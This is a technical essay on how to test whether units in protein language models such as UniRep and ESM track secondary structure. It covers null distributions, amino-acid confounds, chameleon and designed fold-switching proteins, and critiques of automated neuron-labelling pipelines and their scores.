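A null distribution is the range of correlations that the same analysis produces when the link under test is absent. Researchers usually get one by scrambling the data. This can go wrong, although The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes such randomization tests as "simple to apply and difficult to get wrong". Meijer first shuffled the price series point by point, and 41.5% of the neurons still came out as significant. Shuffling had destroyed the slow trends, so the shuffled series were much less likely than the real one to match a neuron's activity by chance.

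Two other methods worked. When Meijer compared the real price series with intact series from other dates, 5.6% of neurons were significant. When he slid the price series earlier or later, 4.2% were. Both methods preserve the trends in the price series and break only its alignment with the neuron.

Applied to secondary structure, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Slide each protein's labels along its chain by a random distance, and move any labels that run off one end to the other. Alternatively, give each protein the labels of an unrelated protein of the same length.
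2. Correlate all 1,900 units with the displaced labels, pooling the proteins exactly as in the real analysis. All units must get the same displaced labels, so that any similarity between units carries over.
3. Write down only the strongest of the 1,900 correlations, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat this B times. The p-value is (1 + the number of runs whose strongest correlation matches or beats the real one) / (B + 1).

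Recording the best unit in every run corrects for having searched many units, because it compares the best unit in the real data with the best unit from each run. Kriegeskorte and colleagues set a threshold in the same way, by recording the largest cluster of active points in each of 1,000 simulated scans that contained no effect. A small B is enough for a first look, since the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B+1), which is already below 0.05 with 20 runs. The third step is unnecessary on held-out families, because only the one chosen unit is tested there.

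Harris gives a stricter version for a single pair of series, with a proof that it keeps the false-positive rate within the chosen significance level. It compares the middle segment of one series with segments of the other at every shift from −N to N. The p-value is m/(N+1), where *m* is the number of these 2N + 1 alignments, including the unshifted one, that give an association at least as strong as the unshifted one. With N = 19, a result is significant at 0.05 only if the true alignment gives a stronger association than all 38 others. In the simulations, this test gave false positives for 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs and detected 869 of 1,000 related ones. It can't be used to search 1,900 units on one protein, because a Bonferroni correction would require N to be about 38,000 and few proteins have even 2,000 residues. Pooling many proteins avoids this problem but loses the exact guarantee.

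The proof also requires one of the two series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behavior is the same along its whole length. Proteins satisfy this only roughly. Their ends are more often coil than their middles, and UniRep's hidden state starts from zero at the first residue and builds up gradually. A unit that was low near the start of every chain could therefore correlate better with the helix labels than its shifted versions do, even if it didn't track helices. Swapping labels between proteins of equal length avoids this problem because the start and end of one protein's labels line up with the start and end of the other protein.

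Shifting and swapping also test different claims. Some proteins are nearly all helix and others nearly all strand. A unit that was uniformly high in the helical proteins and uniformly low in the strand proteins would have a sizeable correlation with helices, even with no information about where in a protein they are. Swapping would remove that correlation, so the unit would pass the test. Shifting leaves each protein's share of helices unchanged, so the unit would correlate about as strongly with shifted labels as with real ones, and it would fail. The shifted null is therefore more relevant to a claim about residues, ideally with chain ends left out.

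Both methods test whether the unit and the labels are related at all. A different kind of null changes the network instead of the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which standard methods found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The paper's example is an untrained BERT, a language model for text, with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. These correlations are weak enough that a correction for multiple tests should remove them, but the paper warns of harder cases, where an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

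The paper recommends several such comparisons, two of which would bear directly on unit 341. One is to rotate UniRep's recorded hidden states at random, so that each new coordinate mixes all 1,900 units, and then find the coordinate in each rotated copy that correlates best with helices. The rotated copies hold the same information as the original. If their best coordinates correlated with helices as well as unit 341 does, unit 341 would be no more special than an arbitrary direction.

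The other test is to repeat the whole search in a UniRep with random weights. Its hidden state would still depend on the most recent amino acids, and some of its units would correlate with helices for that reason alone. Only the amount by which unit 341's correlation exceeds the highest of theirs would be evidence of something UniRep learned.

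## Separating structure from amino acid identity

Amino acids differ in their helix and strand propensities, so a unit that only detects amino acid types will still correlate with structure. Published propensities can be used to estimate how strong this correlation can get, and the estimate is close to unit 341's correlation with structure.

### What residue types can produce alone

Peter Chou and Gerald Fasman measured these tendencies in the 1970s by counting residues in known structures. The helix propensity of an amino acid *a* is

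P(a) = (share of *a*'s residues that lie in helices) ÷ (share of all residues that lie in helices)

In Chou and Fasman's 1978 table, glutamate has a helix propensity of 1.51, alanine 1.42 and leucine 1.21, while glycine and proline both have 0.57. Valine has a near-average helix propensity of 1.06 but a strand propensity of 1.70.

Take an invented unit that is on at eight amino acids (alanine, glutamate, histidine, lysine, leucine, methionine, glutamine and arginine) and off at the other twelve, whatever surrounds them. Suppose this puts it on at 62% of helix residues and 44% of the rest. If 35% of residues are in helices, the unit is on at 50% of all residues, and its correlation with the helix labels is

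r = (0.62 − 0.44) ÷ 0.50 × √(0.35 × 0.65) ≈ 0.17

The gap between 62% and 44% is realistic because it gives the group a propensity of 0.62 ÷ 0.503 = 1.23, equal to the average of the eight values in Chou and Fasman's table.

A graded unit whose activation at each residue equaled that amino acid's propensity would do a little better. Assuming typical amino acid frequencies, its correlation would be about 0.21. This is roughly the maximum for any unit that depends only on the current residue. Unit 341 reaches 0.33, so it almost certainly depends on neighboring residues too. Alley and colleagues are probably right that it goes beyond individual amino acids, though what it adds could be quite simple.

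### Averaging over neighbors

Neighboring residues usually share a structural label, so a neighbor's amino acid type is also evidence about a residue's label. Averaging over several residues preserves the tendency they share and reduces the variation due to individual types. The estimates below assume that helices average 11 residues and end at random, and that neighboring residues' types are related only through their labels.

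| Residues averaged | On/off unit, window centered on the residue | On/off unit, current and preceding residues | Unit graded by propensity, current and preceding residues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 11 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

UniRep reads from left to right, so the relevant columns are the last two. A running average of helix propensity over seven residues would correlate with helices at 0.34, about the same as unit 341. A recurrent unit could easily compute a similar average.

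Reproducing the strand correlation at the same time is harder, because helix and strand propensities are almost unrelated across the 20 amino acids. For example, leucine is high on both, and glycine and proline are low on both. Under the same assumptions, a running average that weighted the two similarly would have correlations of only about 0.24 with helices and −0.26 with strands, compared with 0.33 and −0.35 for unit 341. This is weak evidence that the unit does more than a plain average. Some real proteins are nearly all helix and others nearly all strand, so even distant residues help predict the label, which would strengthen both of the running average's correlations. Computing the running average on the same 3,720 proteins would give a much better comparison.

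A running average would also produce an activation profile along helices. With the on/off unit and a window of seven, the expected activation is 0.44 in the coil before a helix, 0.47 at the helix's first residue and 0.62 from the seventh onward. It falls back over the seven residues after the helix ends. Averaged over thousands of helices, the profile is a smooth hump. The curves of Alley and colleagues include only about three flanking residues on each side of a helix of 11, so they would show only the start of this fall.

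Amino acid preferences also vary by position along a helix. Serine, threonine, asparagine and aspartate are common just before the first turn, and glycine is common just after the last. A neuron that responded only to amino acid identity could therefore also change its activation sharply at the ends of helices.

### Neurons matched to amino acid groups

The same confound affects the secondary-structure neurons that Pomerants and colleagues report in ESM-3. They took the neurons that mattered most consistently when the models filled in repeats and recorded their activations on about 3,000 proteins. They then compared every neuron with a long list of "concepts". Each concept is a set of residues, such as all residues inside a repeat, all residues of one amino acid type, or all residues belonging to a group of types. There are 110 groups of types that evolution readily exchanges for one another,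 further groups based on chemical properties, and four based on Chou and Fasman's tendencies:

- helix formers: alanine, glutamate, histidine, lysine, leucine, methionine, glutamine and arginine
- sheet formers: cysteine, phenylalanine, isoleucine, threonine, valine, tryptophan and tyrosine
- turn formers: aspartate, asparagine and serine
- helix breakers: proline and glycine

These lists classify amino acids as helix formers or sheet formers. They don't use structural labels from DSSP, so an alanine counts as a helix former even in the middle of a strand.

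One study computed, for each neuron and concept, the AUROC with which the neuron's activation separates residues in the concept from the rest. Activations in these models can be negative, so the study reversed the score when a neuron was mostly negative on the concept. It then matched each neuron to the concept with the highest score. As a baseline, it replaced every concept with a random set of residues of the same size and again kept the best score. Almost all neurons scored far higher on the real concepts. The baseline shows that the matches aren't due to chance or to the number of concepts tried, but it can't distinguish between overlapping concepts, because a neuron for alanine and a neuron for helices would both beat random residues.

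Most neurons best matched a single amino acid, and the next most common match was a group of amino acids that often replace one another during evolution. The closest matches were in early layers. Recording only one concept per neuron can hide part of its behavior. For example, neuron 788 in layer 8 of ESM-3 has positive activations on phenylalanine and negative activations on tyrosine, a very similar amino acid.

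The most striking structural match is neuron 3282 in layer 2 of ESM-3, which has an AUROC of 0.997 for helix breakers. It detects proline and glycine almost perfectly, but these amino acids are poor indicators of structure. By Chou and Fasman's figures, they make up about 7% of helix residues and 15% of other residues, so even a perfect detector of them would have an AUROC of only about 0.54 for telling residues outside helices from residues inside them.

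In ESM-C, no neuron scored above 0.75 for helix breakers, though some neurons detect other amino acid groups accurately. For example, neuron 907 in layer 7 picks out arginine, lysine and tryptophan with an AUROC of 0.995. Pomerants and colleagues suggest that ESM-3's broader training data may explain the difference between the two models.

This explanation has some merit. Proline and glycine are chemically quite different and rarely replace each other in evolution, so their shared effect on helices is an obvious reason to group them. The neuron is then some evidence that ESM-3 sorts amino acids partly by structural role. But both amino acids are also common in turns and loops, and a network could learn from sequences alone that they occur in similar surroundings.

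The comparison between models also favors ESM-3. Pomerants and colleagues made helix breakers a separate group partly because they had looked through ESM-3's neurons by hand and often found ones selective for proline and glycine. The selection of neurons was also less stable in ESM-C, so a proline-and-glycine neuron could more easily have dropped out there. They repeated the selection five times and kept neurons that appeared at least four times, which left 3,510 of the 19,233 that had appeared at all in ESM-C, compared with 3,394 of 9,461 in ESM-3.

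A neuron that tracked actual helices would probably have gone unnoticed in either model. Suppose a neuron were on at every residue that DSSP labels as helix and off everywhere else. Using the percentages of the invented unit, its AUROC for the helix-former group would be about 0.58, below the 0.75 cutoff that Pomerants and colleagues used to count such matches. The study therefore doesn't show whether ESM-3 or ESM-C has neurons that track helices.

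### Holding the amino acid fixed

Protein language models receive only the sequence, so every activation is a function of the sequence. A test can therefore show only that a unit carries information beyond some simple function of the sequence, such as the current residue's type or a weighted sum over its neighbors. The result depends on which function is used as the control. If the control were a good structure predictor, even a perfect helix unit would appear to add nothing.

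Below are the expected results of four tests on three kinds of unit. The averaging unit averages the on/off unit's output over the current residue and the six before it.

| Test | Detects types only | Averages types | Tracks helices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for helix among residues of the same type | 0.50 | about 0.65 | well above 0.5 |
| Correlation left after subtracting a weighted sum of nearby types | 0 | 0 | above 0 |
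| Last residue of a seven-residue peptide that is a helix in one protein and a strand in another | no difference | no difference | higher in the helix |
| Two designed proteins that differ by one residue but fold differently, far from that residue | no difference | no difference | higher where the residue is helical |

The subtraction in the second row is an ordinary regression. One fits

activation at *i* = b + Σₖ w(k, type of residue *i*+*k*) + eᵢ

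where *k* runs from, say, −7 to 7 and *w* holds a separate weight for each amino acid at each distance. That makes 300 weights, which is few compared with hundreds of thousands of residues. The remainder eᵢ is the part of the activation that no weighted sum of nearby types can explain. One then correlates it with the helix labels, on protein families that played no part in the fit. If unit 341's correlation fell from 0.33 to nearly zero, the unit would be little more than a weighted count of amino acids. If a sizeable correlation remained, the unit would have to respond to combinations of residues, such as a water-avoiding residue at every third or fourth position.

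*Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) applies the same-type test to ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2. It tests features found by a sparse autoencoder instead of individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. The paper computes each feature's AUROC separately for every residue type in every protein, so it compares the leucines of one protein, for example, only with one another. A feature that only detected leucine would score 0.5 in that comparison.

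Residue type could be predicted perfectly from the features (AUROC 1.0), so their apparent detection of burial might have reflected residue type alone. But burial could still be predicted with an AUROC of 0.95 when residue type was held fixed, which is good evidence that the features contain information about burial beyond residue type. The result is weaker evidence about models trained only on sequences, because the part of ESMFold studied learned from known structures. It also concerns burial rather than helices or strands.

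According to *Structure, Not Sequence*, residue type can distort the choice of a feature as well as its score. Searching for the unit with the highest ordinary score favors units that detect residue type. A better search would rank UniRep's 1,900 units by their score among residues of the same type, and unit 341 might not come first. The paper also notes that residue type is sometimes part of the property being tested. A disulfide bond requires cysteine, for example, so holding type fixed would remove a legitimate part of the signal. This is less of a problem for helices, because all 20 amino acids occur in them.

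The same-type test fixes the type of one residue but lets its neighbors vary, so the averaging unit still scores about 0.65 in the table. The test therefore needs to be paired with the regression.

In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) tried to use the shape of the backbone to predict where a feature is active. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters. The predictor used 44 measurements of the 21 residues around each position, including curvature, twist, contacts with the rest of the protein and five measures of amino acid composition. Separate predictors used short sequence motifs, position in the chain, or database annotations.

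In layer 4, backbone shape predicted 93% of the features better than chance. But motifs predicted 78% better than chance and chain position 79%, so passing this test doesn't show that a feature is structural. The null distribution was also lenient because Setlur and colleagues shuffled the active residues within each protein one by one, which breaks up runs of neighboring active residues.

The strength of the predictions, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, is more informative. Random guessing scores about 0.01 because a typical feature is active at only 1% of residues. Among the layer 4 features that passed the test, 6% scored above 0.6 on new proteins, another 12% scored between 0.3 and 0.6, and the rest scored below 0.3. For the high-scoring features, the predictor relied mostly on shape and less on composition.

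This is the most direct evidence so far that some features of a sequence-only model follow local structure, but the control for amino acid identity was coarse. One of the five composition measures is the share of "hydrophobic" residues, which groups alanine and leucine with valine and isoleucine. Alanine and leucine favor helices more than valine and isoleucine, which are the strongest strand formers. The composition measures don't capture that difference, but curvature and twist can, so the predictor may have used shape partly as a stand-in for amino acid type. Giving the predictor the exact amino acid at each position would be a fairer test. The structures were also mostly AlphaFold predictions, and Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that using one model's predictions to interpret another may be circular.

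### Identical peptides that fold differently

Chameleon sequences, which are short sequences that form a helix in one protein and a strand in another, provide a cleaner control. *Chameleon sequences* (Slupina, Stapor and colleagues, 2025) describes ChSeq, a database of these sequences with lengths from 6 to 12 residues. *Chameleon sequences reveal structural effects in proteins representing micelle‐like distribution of hydrophobicity* reports that, under ChSeq's strict criterion, the database contains 777 pairs of unrelated proteins that share a chameleon sequence of seven residues and 24 pairs that share one of eight.

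The test would run both complete proteins through the model and compare the unit's activation at the last residue of the shared peptide. A unit that depended only on the last seven residues or fewer would have the same activation in both. The test would then count the pairs in which the helical copy has the higher activation. If the pairs were independent, 777 would be enough to detect a unit with higher activation in the helical copy in about 54% of pairs. With only 24 pairs, the helical copy would need to have the higher activation in at least 18.

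The helical copy of the peptide probably has more helix-forming residues on either side, so a unit that averaged helix propensity over 20 residues would pass this test without tracking helices. Subtracting a weighted sum of the flanking amino acid types from the unit's activation first would largely correct for this. UniRep reads sequences from left to right, so it can't use residues after the peptide, which may decide whether it forms a helix or a strand. A failure would therefore be weaker evidence against a unit in UniRep than against one in an ESM model.

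One can also compare a peptide by itself with the same peptide inside a protein. *Analysis of Conformational Variation in Macromolecular Structural Models* describes a peptide from Factor VIII, a blood-clotting protein, that forms a helix in isolation but a strand within its domain. The standard predictor PSIPRED assigned it 63% helix and 22% strand, so its local preferences favor the wrong structure for the complete protein. The activation of a unit that tracks helical structure should drop when the rest of the domain is added to the input.

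### Designed pairs

*Structure of the Hydrophobic Core Determines the 3D Protein Structure* describes GA98 and GB98, two designed proteins of 56 residues that differ only at position 45, which is leucine in GA98 and tyrosine in GB98. GA98 folds into three helices, while GB98 folds into four strands and a helix. Many residues are therefore in a helix in one protein and in a strand in the other, even though almost all of their neighbors in the sequence are the same.

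The sequences differ at position 45, where a change in the unit's activation could reflect the amino acid rather than the fold, because leucine favors helices more than tyrosine does. It is more useful to compare activations at positions far enough away that a local average would not include position 45. As a control, one can make other substitutions that leave the fold unchanged and check that they change the unit's activation less.

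GA98 and GB98 provide little evidence about UniRep's unit 341, because the model's hidden states for the two proteins are identical through position 44 and could differ only at the last 12 residues. The ESM models are much better suited to this test.

*SSDraw*, which describes a program for drawing secondary structure, lists more variants in a series where one to three mutations at a time switch the fold back and forth. For example, three mutations turn GB95 into the three-helix GA95, and two more lead to GB98. GB98-T25I is better left out because *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* describes it as switching between folds itself. The others are closely related, so even a consistent result across all of them would be one case study, not a sample of proteins in general.

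These proteins are difficult for structure predictors. In *Leveraging Sequence Purification for Accurate Prediction of Multiple Conformational States with AlphaFold2*, AlphaFold2 with default settings predicted the fold of GB98 correctly in only two of five attempts. CFold, which uses the same architecture, wrongly predicted that GA98 and GB98 can each take both folds. If a unit in ESM-2 failed to distinguish the pair, the model as a whole might not represent the difference. It would be sensible to check first whether a classifier using all the units can tell the two folds apart, because if it can't, one unit's failure is weak evidence that the unit doesn't encode structure.

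Natural fold-switching proteins are of limited use for separating structure from amino acid identity. Lee and Porter (2026), in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, recommend them as test cases for how well a method generalizes. But each of these proteins has one sequence and two structures, so a model that receives only the sequence produces one set of activations, which can't be compared between the structures. The labels from either structure are also partly wrong. Related proteins that each keep a single fold would make better comparisons, although their sequences differ in more places.

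Memorization is a further problem. *Fold-switching Proteins* (2025), a review, discusses RfaH, a protein with a domain that can fold into either helices or strands. When researchers retrained AlphaFold2 without the helical structure, it predicted strands instead, so its earlier helical prediction depended on having that structure in the training data. A language model trained only on sequences can't memorize structures, but it can memorize a family's sequences, so testing a unit on proteins from families in the training data may overstate how well it tracks structure in new ones.

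### Burial, chain position and protein family

A unit can also correlate with helices through properties other than residue type. Burial is an obvious candidate, since residues in helices and strands are on average more buried than those in coil. Burial alone is unlikely to explain unit 341, because a unit that tracked burial should have its highest or lowest average in coil, whereas unit 341's average in coil lies between its averages in strands and helices. For other units, one can control for burial by comparing helix residues only with non-helix residues of the same type and similar solvent accessibility.

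*Structure, Not Sequence* reports that a residue's distance from the center of the protein identified catalytic sites, where an enzyme carries out its reaction, with an AUROC of 0.82. A feature with the same score might therefore track little more than how central a residue is.

Position in the chain matters because the ends of proteins are more often coil. Setlur and colleagues tested for position with simple rules such as "among the first 20 residues" or "in the second tenth of the chain". A test of a helix unit can control for position by adding the same rules to the regression or by comparing residues at similar positions.

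Protein family may be the largest of these confounds. *When Does Structure Help?* (2026) warns that if residues from one protein appear in both the training and test data, a probe can learn to recognize the protein instead of anything general about residues. Differences between proteins can also raise a single unit's correlation with the helix labels, even when no probe is trained. Suppose the share of helix residues varies between proteins with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the helix labels themselves have a standard deviation of 0.477. A unit whose value was constant within each protein and proportional to that share would have a correlation of 0.2 ÷ 0.477 ≈ 0.42 with the labels, which is higher than unit 341's.

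Subtracting each protein's average activation from the unit's activations, and its fraction of residues in helices from its helix labels, removes the average differences between proteins before the two are correlated. Alley and colleagues report only a correlation of 0.33 pooled across proteins, so it is unclear how much of it comes from differences within proteins.

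## Automatic labels for every neuron in a model

Examining neurons one at a time is slow, and even a small protein model has thousands of them. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, by Arjun Banerjee and three colleagues at Berkeley, uses text models to label the neurons in ESM-2. One model writes a one-sentence description of each neuron, and another tests how well the description predicts the neuron's activity. The approach comes from a 2023 project in which OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older text model.

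### The labeling pipeline

The method has four steps.

1. **Proteins.** Banerjee and colleagues sampled 500,000 sequences of under 1,024 residues from UniProt, a public protein database. They kept UniProt's written annotations, such as a protein's function, domains and location in the cell. They also computed 13 numbers for each protein, including its length, its charge at pH 7, its GRAVY score (average tendency to avoid water) and the fractions of helix, turn and sheet.
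2. **Activations.** They ran each sequence through the model and recorded a single activation per neuron for the whole protein. The paper doesn't specify how they combined the values at individual residues. For each neuron, they stored the proteins with the highest and lowest relative activation.
3. **Candidate labels.** They gave the top proteins, with their annotations and numbers, to GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and asked for the one or two features that the proteins shared. They sampled several candidates per neuron.
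4. **Scoring.** They trained Longformer, a text model built for long inputs, to predict the activation on a scale from 0 to 10. This "simulator" receives the candidate label, the protein's sequence, and its annotations and numbers.

The score of a candidate label *h* is the Pearson correlation, over held-out proteins *x* with descriptors *f*, between the simulator's prediction S and the neuron's activation φ:

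r(h) = Corr( S(h, x, f), φ(x) )

Each neuron gets the candidate label with the highest score. Banerjee and colleagues did this for the versions of ESM-2 with 8 million, 35 million and 3 billion parameters, and later used the labels to choose neurons for steering.

The labeled units are probably entries of the residual stream, or of a vector that a layer adds to it, rather than MLP neurons. Such entries are less likely than MLP neurons to have clean meanings. PLMNeuron, the project's Hugging Face page, lists about 92,200 rows of labels for the largest model. That model has 36 layers and 2,560 residual-stream coordinates, so one unit per coordinate and layer would make 92,160, whereas it has four times as many MLP neurons. The six labels printed for the 12-layer model all have an index below 480, the width of its residual stream. The chance of that would be about one in 4,000 if they were drawn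 at random from its 1,920 MLP neurons per layer. However, one unit per coordinate and layer would give the three models only about 100,000 labeled units in total, and the abstract reports "hundreds of thousands".

The paper does not report a typical value of r for the chosen labels, so readers cannot tell from the published results whether most labels predict activations well, moderately or hardly at all. It also does not report how many neurons have helix or strand labels.

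### What the descriptors describe

The pipeline attaches every descriptor to a protein as a whole, including UniProt annotations that concern only a part of it, such as a domain. It then compares them with one activation.

Another problem is that the secondary-structure fractions measure amino-acid composition, not secondary structure. Banerjee and colleagues computed them with Biopython, a standard software library. Biopython's *Bio.SeqUtils.ProtParam module* defines the "helix" fraction as the share of residues that are glutamate, methionine, alanine, leucine or lysine. The "sheet" fraction is the share that are valine, isoleucine, tyrosine, phenylalanine, tryptophan, leucine or threonine. Leucine counts toward both. Scrambling the residues would destroy a protein's helices but leave both fractions unchanged.

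This can be far off. In the documentation's own example, Biopython gives a helix fraction of 0.33 to a fibroblast growth factor, a type of protein that folds into strands with almost no helix. Releases before 1.82 also returned the sheet fraction where the helix fraction should be. The paper doesn't give the version used. If it was one of those releases, the beta-sheet label of neuron 204 in layer 4 would refer to helix-forming amino acids.

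Three hypothetical units illustrate how the pipeline would assign labels. The first is active at every residue in a helix and inactive elsewhere. The second is active at the five "helix" amino acids. The third has the same value at every residue of a protein, which is the helix fraction Biopython computes for that protein.

| Unit | Correlation of its protein average with the "helix fraction" | Its maximum in a protein | AUROC for helix residues within a protein |
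|---|---|---|---|
| Detects helices perfectly | below 1 | 1 in nearly every protein | 1.00 |
| Detects five amino acids | 1 | 1 in nearly every protein | about 0.58 |
| Constant within each protein | 1 | same as its average | 0.50 |

If the pipeline averages over residues, a helix label fits the two units that don't track helices better than the one that does. If it takes the maximum, the perfect helix detector has almost the same value in every protein, so it would probably get a label about something else. Whether a unit gets a label such as "helix-rich proteins" is therefore no evidence of whether it marks where a helix lies.

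Labels based on GRAVY scores have a different weakness. A GRAVY score is also an average over amino acid types, and most proteins have a negative one, so "negative GRAVY" fits the top proteins of many neurons just as it fits proteins in general. Two of the six printed labels mention low or negative GRAVY scores. The prompt may have encouraged this, since one of its three sample answers was "Strongly activates for proteins with negative gravy scores".

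### Findings across model sizes

Banerjee and colleagues divided each model's layers into six equal groups and searched the labels in each group for keywords. Labels about charge, hydrophobicity and instability were most frequent in early layers. Labels matching "sheet", "alpha" or "beta" peaked slightly in the middle layers and remained common afterward. Labels about DNA repair, recombination and replication were concentrated in late layers in the two smaller models and more spread out in the largest.

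The order is plausible, because recognizing a function takes more context than detecting charge. But the structural category is the least reliable of the three. "Alpha" and "beta" are also parts of protein names, such as beta-lactamase or the alpha subunit of an enzyme, so some of the matches may be unrelated to helices or strands. According to the project's poster, neurons often combine several features, and some are labeled with both helices and sheets. Because the descriptors count leucine toward both, a neuron that responded more strongly to leucine-rich proteins could get both labels.

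Banerjee and colleagues also found the words "hands", "supercoiling" and "fingers" in the largest model's labels, but only "fingers" in the smallest model's. They suggest that larger models capture finer structural detail. But the difference could also arise because the largest model has 48 times as many labels, if the count above is right. If one label in 3,000 mentioned hands in both models, we would expect about 31 such labels in the largest model and 0.6 in the smallest, which would have none about half the time. Comparing equal-sized random samples of labels would remove this effect.

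### Reading a neuron from its strongest activations

The pipeline's third step relies on the assumption that a neuron encodes whatever its top examples have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this can fail in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They recorded the final-layer vector that the text model BERT uses to represent each of 624,712 sentences from four collections of text. They then looked at the ten sentences from each collection with the highest values on one coordinate of this vector.

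For coordinate 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each collection alone would have supported a confident label. The annotated coordinates had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

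The same study included a control that any labeling project could copy. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held top-activating sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets from single coordinates (80%), 27 of 33 sets from random directions (82%), and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences (14%). The gap between the first two rates and the third is too large to be chance. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), notes that the paper gives no confidence intervals. By a standard formula, they run from about 61% to 91% for coordinates and from 66% to 91% for random directions, so a moderate difference between the two could have gone unnoticed.

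Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The extreme end of almost any direction therefore contains a cluster of related sentences, whether or not the direction is meaningful. Unusual sentences also recur among the top activations. In the question collection, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest supplied 48% of all top activations, and one question about a rap lyric was among the top ten for 56 coordinates.

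Proteins are probably at least as prone to this. UniProt holds thousands of near-copies of some proteins from different species, and a language model gives them similar vectors. If one is among a neuron's top examples, several others are likely to be too. One of the six printed labels describes neuron 323 in layer 1 as activating for flagellins, the proteins that make up the tails of swimming bacteria. The neuron may detect flagellins, but a random direction could have produced an equally specific label. Banerjee and colleagues report neither a random-direction control nor a second labeling run on a different set of proteins, such as only human ones.

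A label can also be wrong about examples that activate the neuron less strongly than its top ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 XL in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), drawn from the roughly 0.6% of neurons with scores of at least 0.8. For each label, they generated sentences containing words that fit it and collected words that activated the neuron. The neurons were active on 64% of the words that fit their labels, and the labels fit 50% of the words that activated the neurons. For example, the neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also responded to "Philadelphia".

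Labels with such errors could still score highly because the scoring used only ten text excerpts, five with top activations and five random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to "2000" and has the label "2000 and 2001". The label is wrong half the time, but its score drops only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If 0.1% of excerpts contain "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%.

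### Better and worse scores

Later research has focused on the scores themselves. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores by damaging correct labels. They made labels too narrow by removing half of the places where they applied, or too broad by adding as many wrong places as there were right ones. A useful score should fall in both cases. Pearson correlation over uniformly sampled inputs fell for more than 99% of neurons in both tests. When half of the inputs were top activations and half were random, as in OpenAI's method, adding wrong places lowered the correlation for only 60% of neurons.

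Only five scores passed both tests: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (the overlap between a label and a neuron's active inputs, divided by their combined extent) and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUROC failed because, when a property is rare, it barely changes if extra positions are wrongly included. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this problem disappears for properties present in more than about 10% of inputs, so AUROC is a sensible measure for helices and strands but a poor one for zinc fingers.

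It is unclear which held-out proteins Banerjee and colleagues used for scoring. They stored the proteins with the highest and lowest activations for each neuron, and a score computed on those alone would be much too high. For example, if a label's predictions correlate with a neuron's activations at 0.30 over all proteins, and both follow a normal distribution, the correlation would be about 0.64 on the proteins with the top and bottom 1% of activations.

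A good score can also come from something other than the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, applied simple rules to published test sets, using only how the test items were assembled. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first, so one rule predicted an activation of 1 throughout those five and 0 elsewhere. Over 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, which had the labels but not the file order.

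The labels still have some value. Another model that Chen tested on the same neurons averaged 0.197 with the real labels and 0.017 when each neuron got another neuron's label, so most of its score came from the labels. Chen also found no proof that such shortcuts had changed published rankings. But a score of 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing what a rule that ignores the label would score.

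The simulator in the ESM-2 pipeline can predict activations without using the label, because its prompt also contains the neuron's identification number, the full sequence and all the descriptors. During training, it could learn that a certain neuron activates more strongly on long or highly charged proteins, and then predict that neuron's activations from the number instead of the label. The choice among candidate labels for that neuron would then be close to random, even if every candidate scored well.

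Even an accurate label may describe something the network never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared text models with copies whose weights were random. They labeled the latents of sparse autoencoders rather than neurons. (MIT News describes a similar use of Claude, Anthropic's text model, to label latents in protein models.) In many settings, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, especially among larger models. The random networks' latents tended to respond to one or a few specific words, so their labels were accurate but trivial.

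Units in a protein model with random weights would still reflect amino acid types, and GRAVY, charge and Biopython's helix fraction depend almost entirely on those types. An ESM-2 with random weights could therefore have many units with accurate labels about "helix-rich" proteins.

### How to score a structural label

A score for a helix label should separate two kinds of success: predicting which proteins activate a unit, and predicting where in a protein it is active. A formula that Chen uses for text excerpts does the same for proteins:

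r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r is the correlation between actual and predicted activations over all residues, and η² is the share of the variance in actual activations that comes from differences between protein averages. η̂² is the same share for the predictions. r_b is the correlation between the actual and predicted protein averages, weighted by protein length, and r_w is the correlation between what is left after subtracting those averages. A label that describes only whole proteins gives every residue in a protein the same prediction, so η̂ is 1, the first term is zero, and r can't exceed η.

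For a perfect helix detector, η would be about 0.42, the correlation estimated earlier for a unit that is constant within each protein. The label "helix-rich proteins" could therefore score no higher than about 0.42, even if the simulator were given every protein's exact helix content, whereas "residues in helices" could score up to 1. Reporting r_w alongside r would show which label fits a neuron better.

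The rest of the procedure follows from the failures above.

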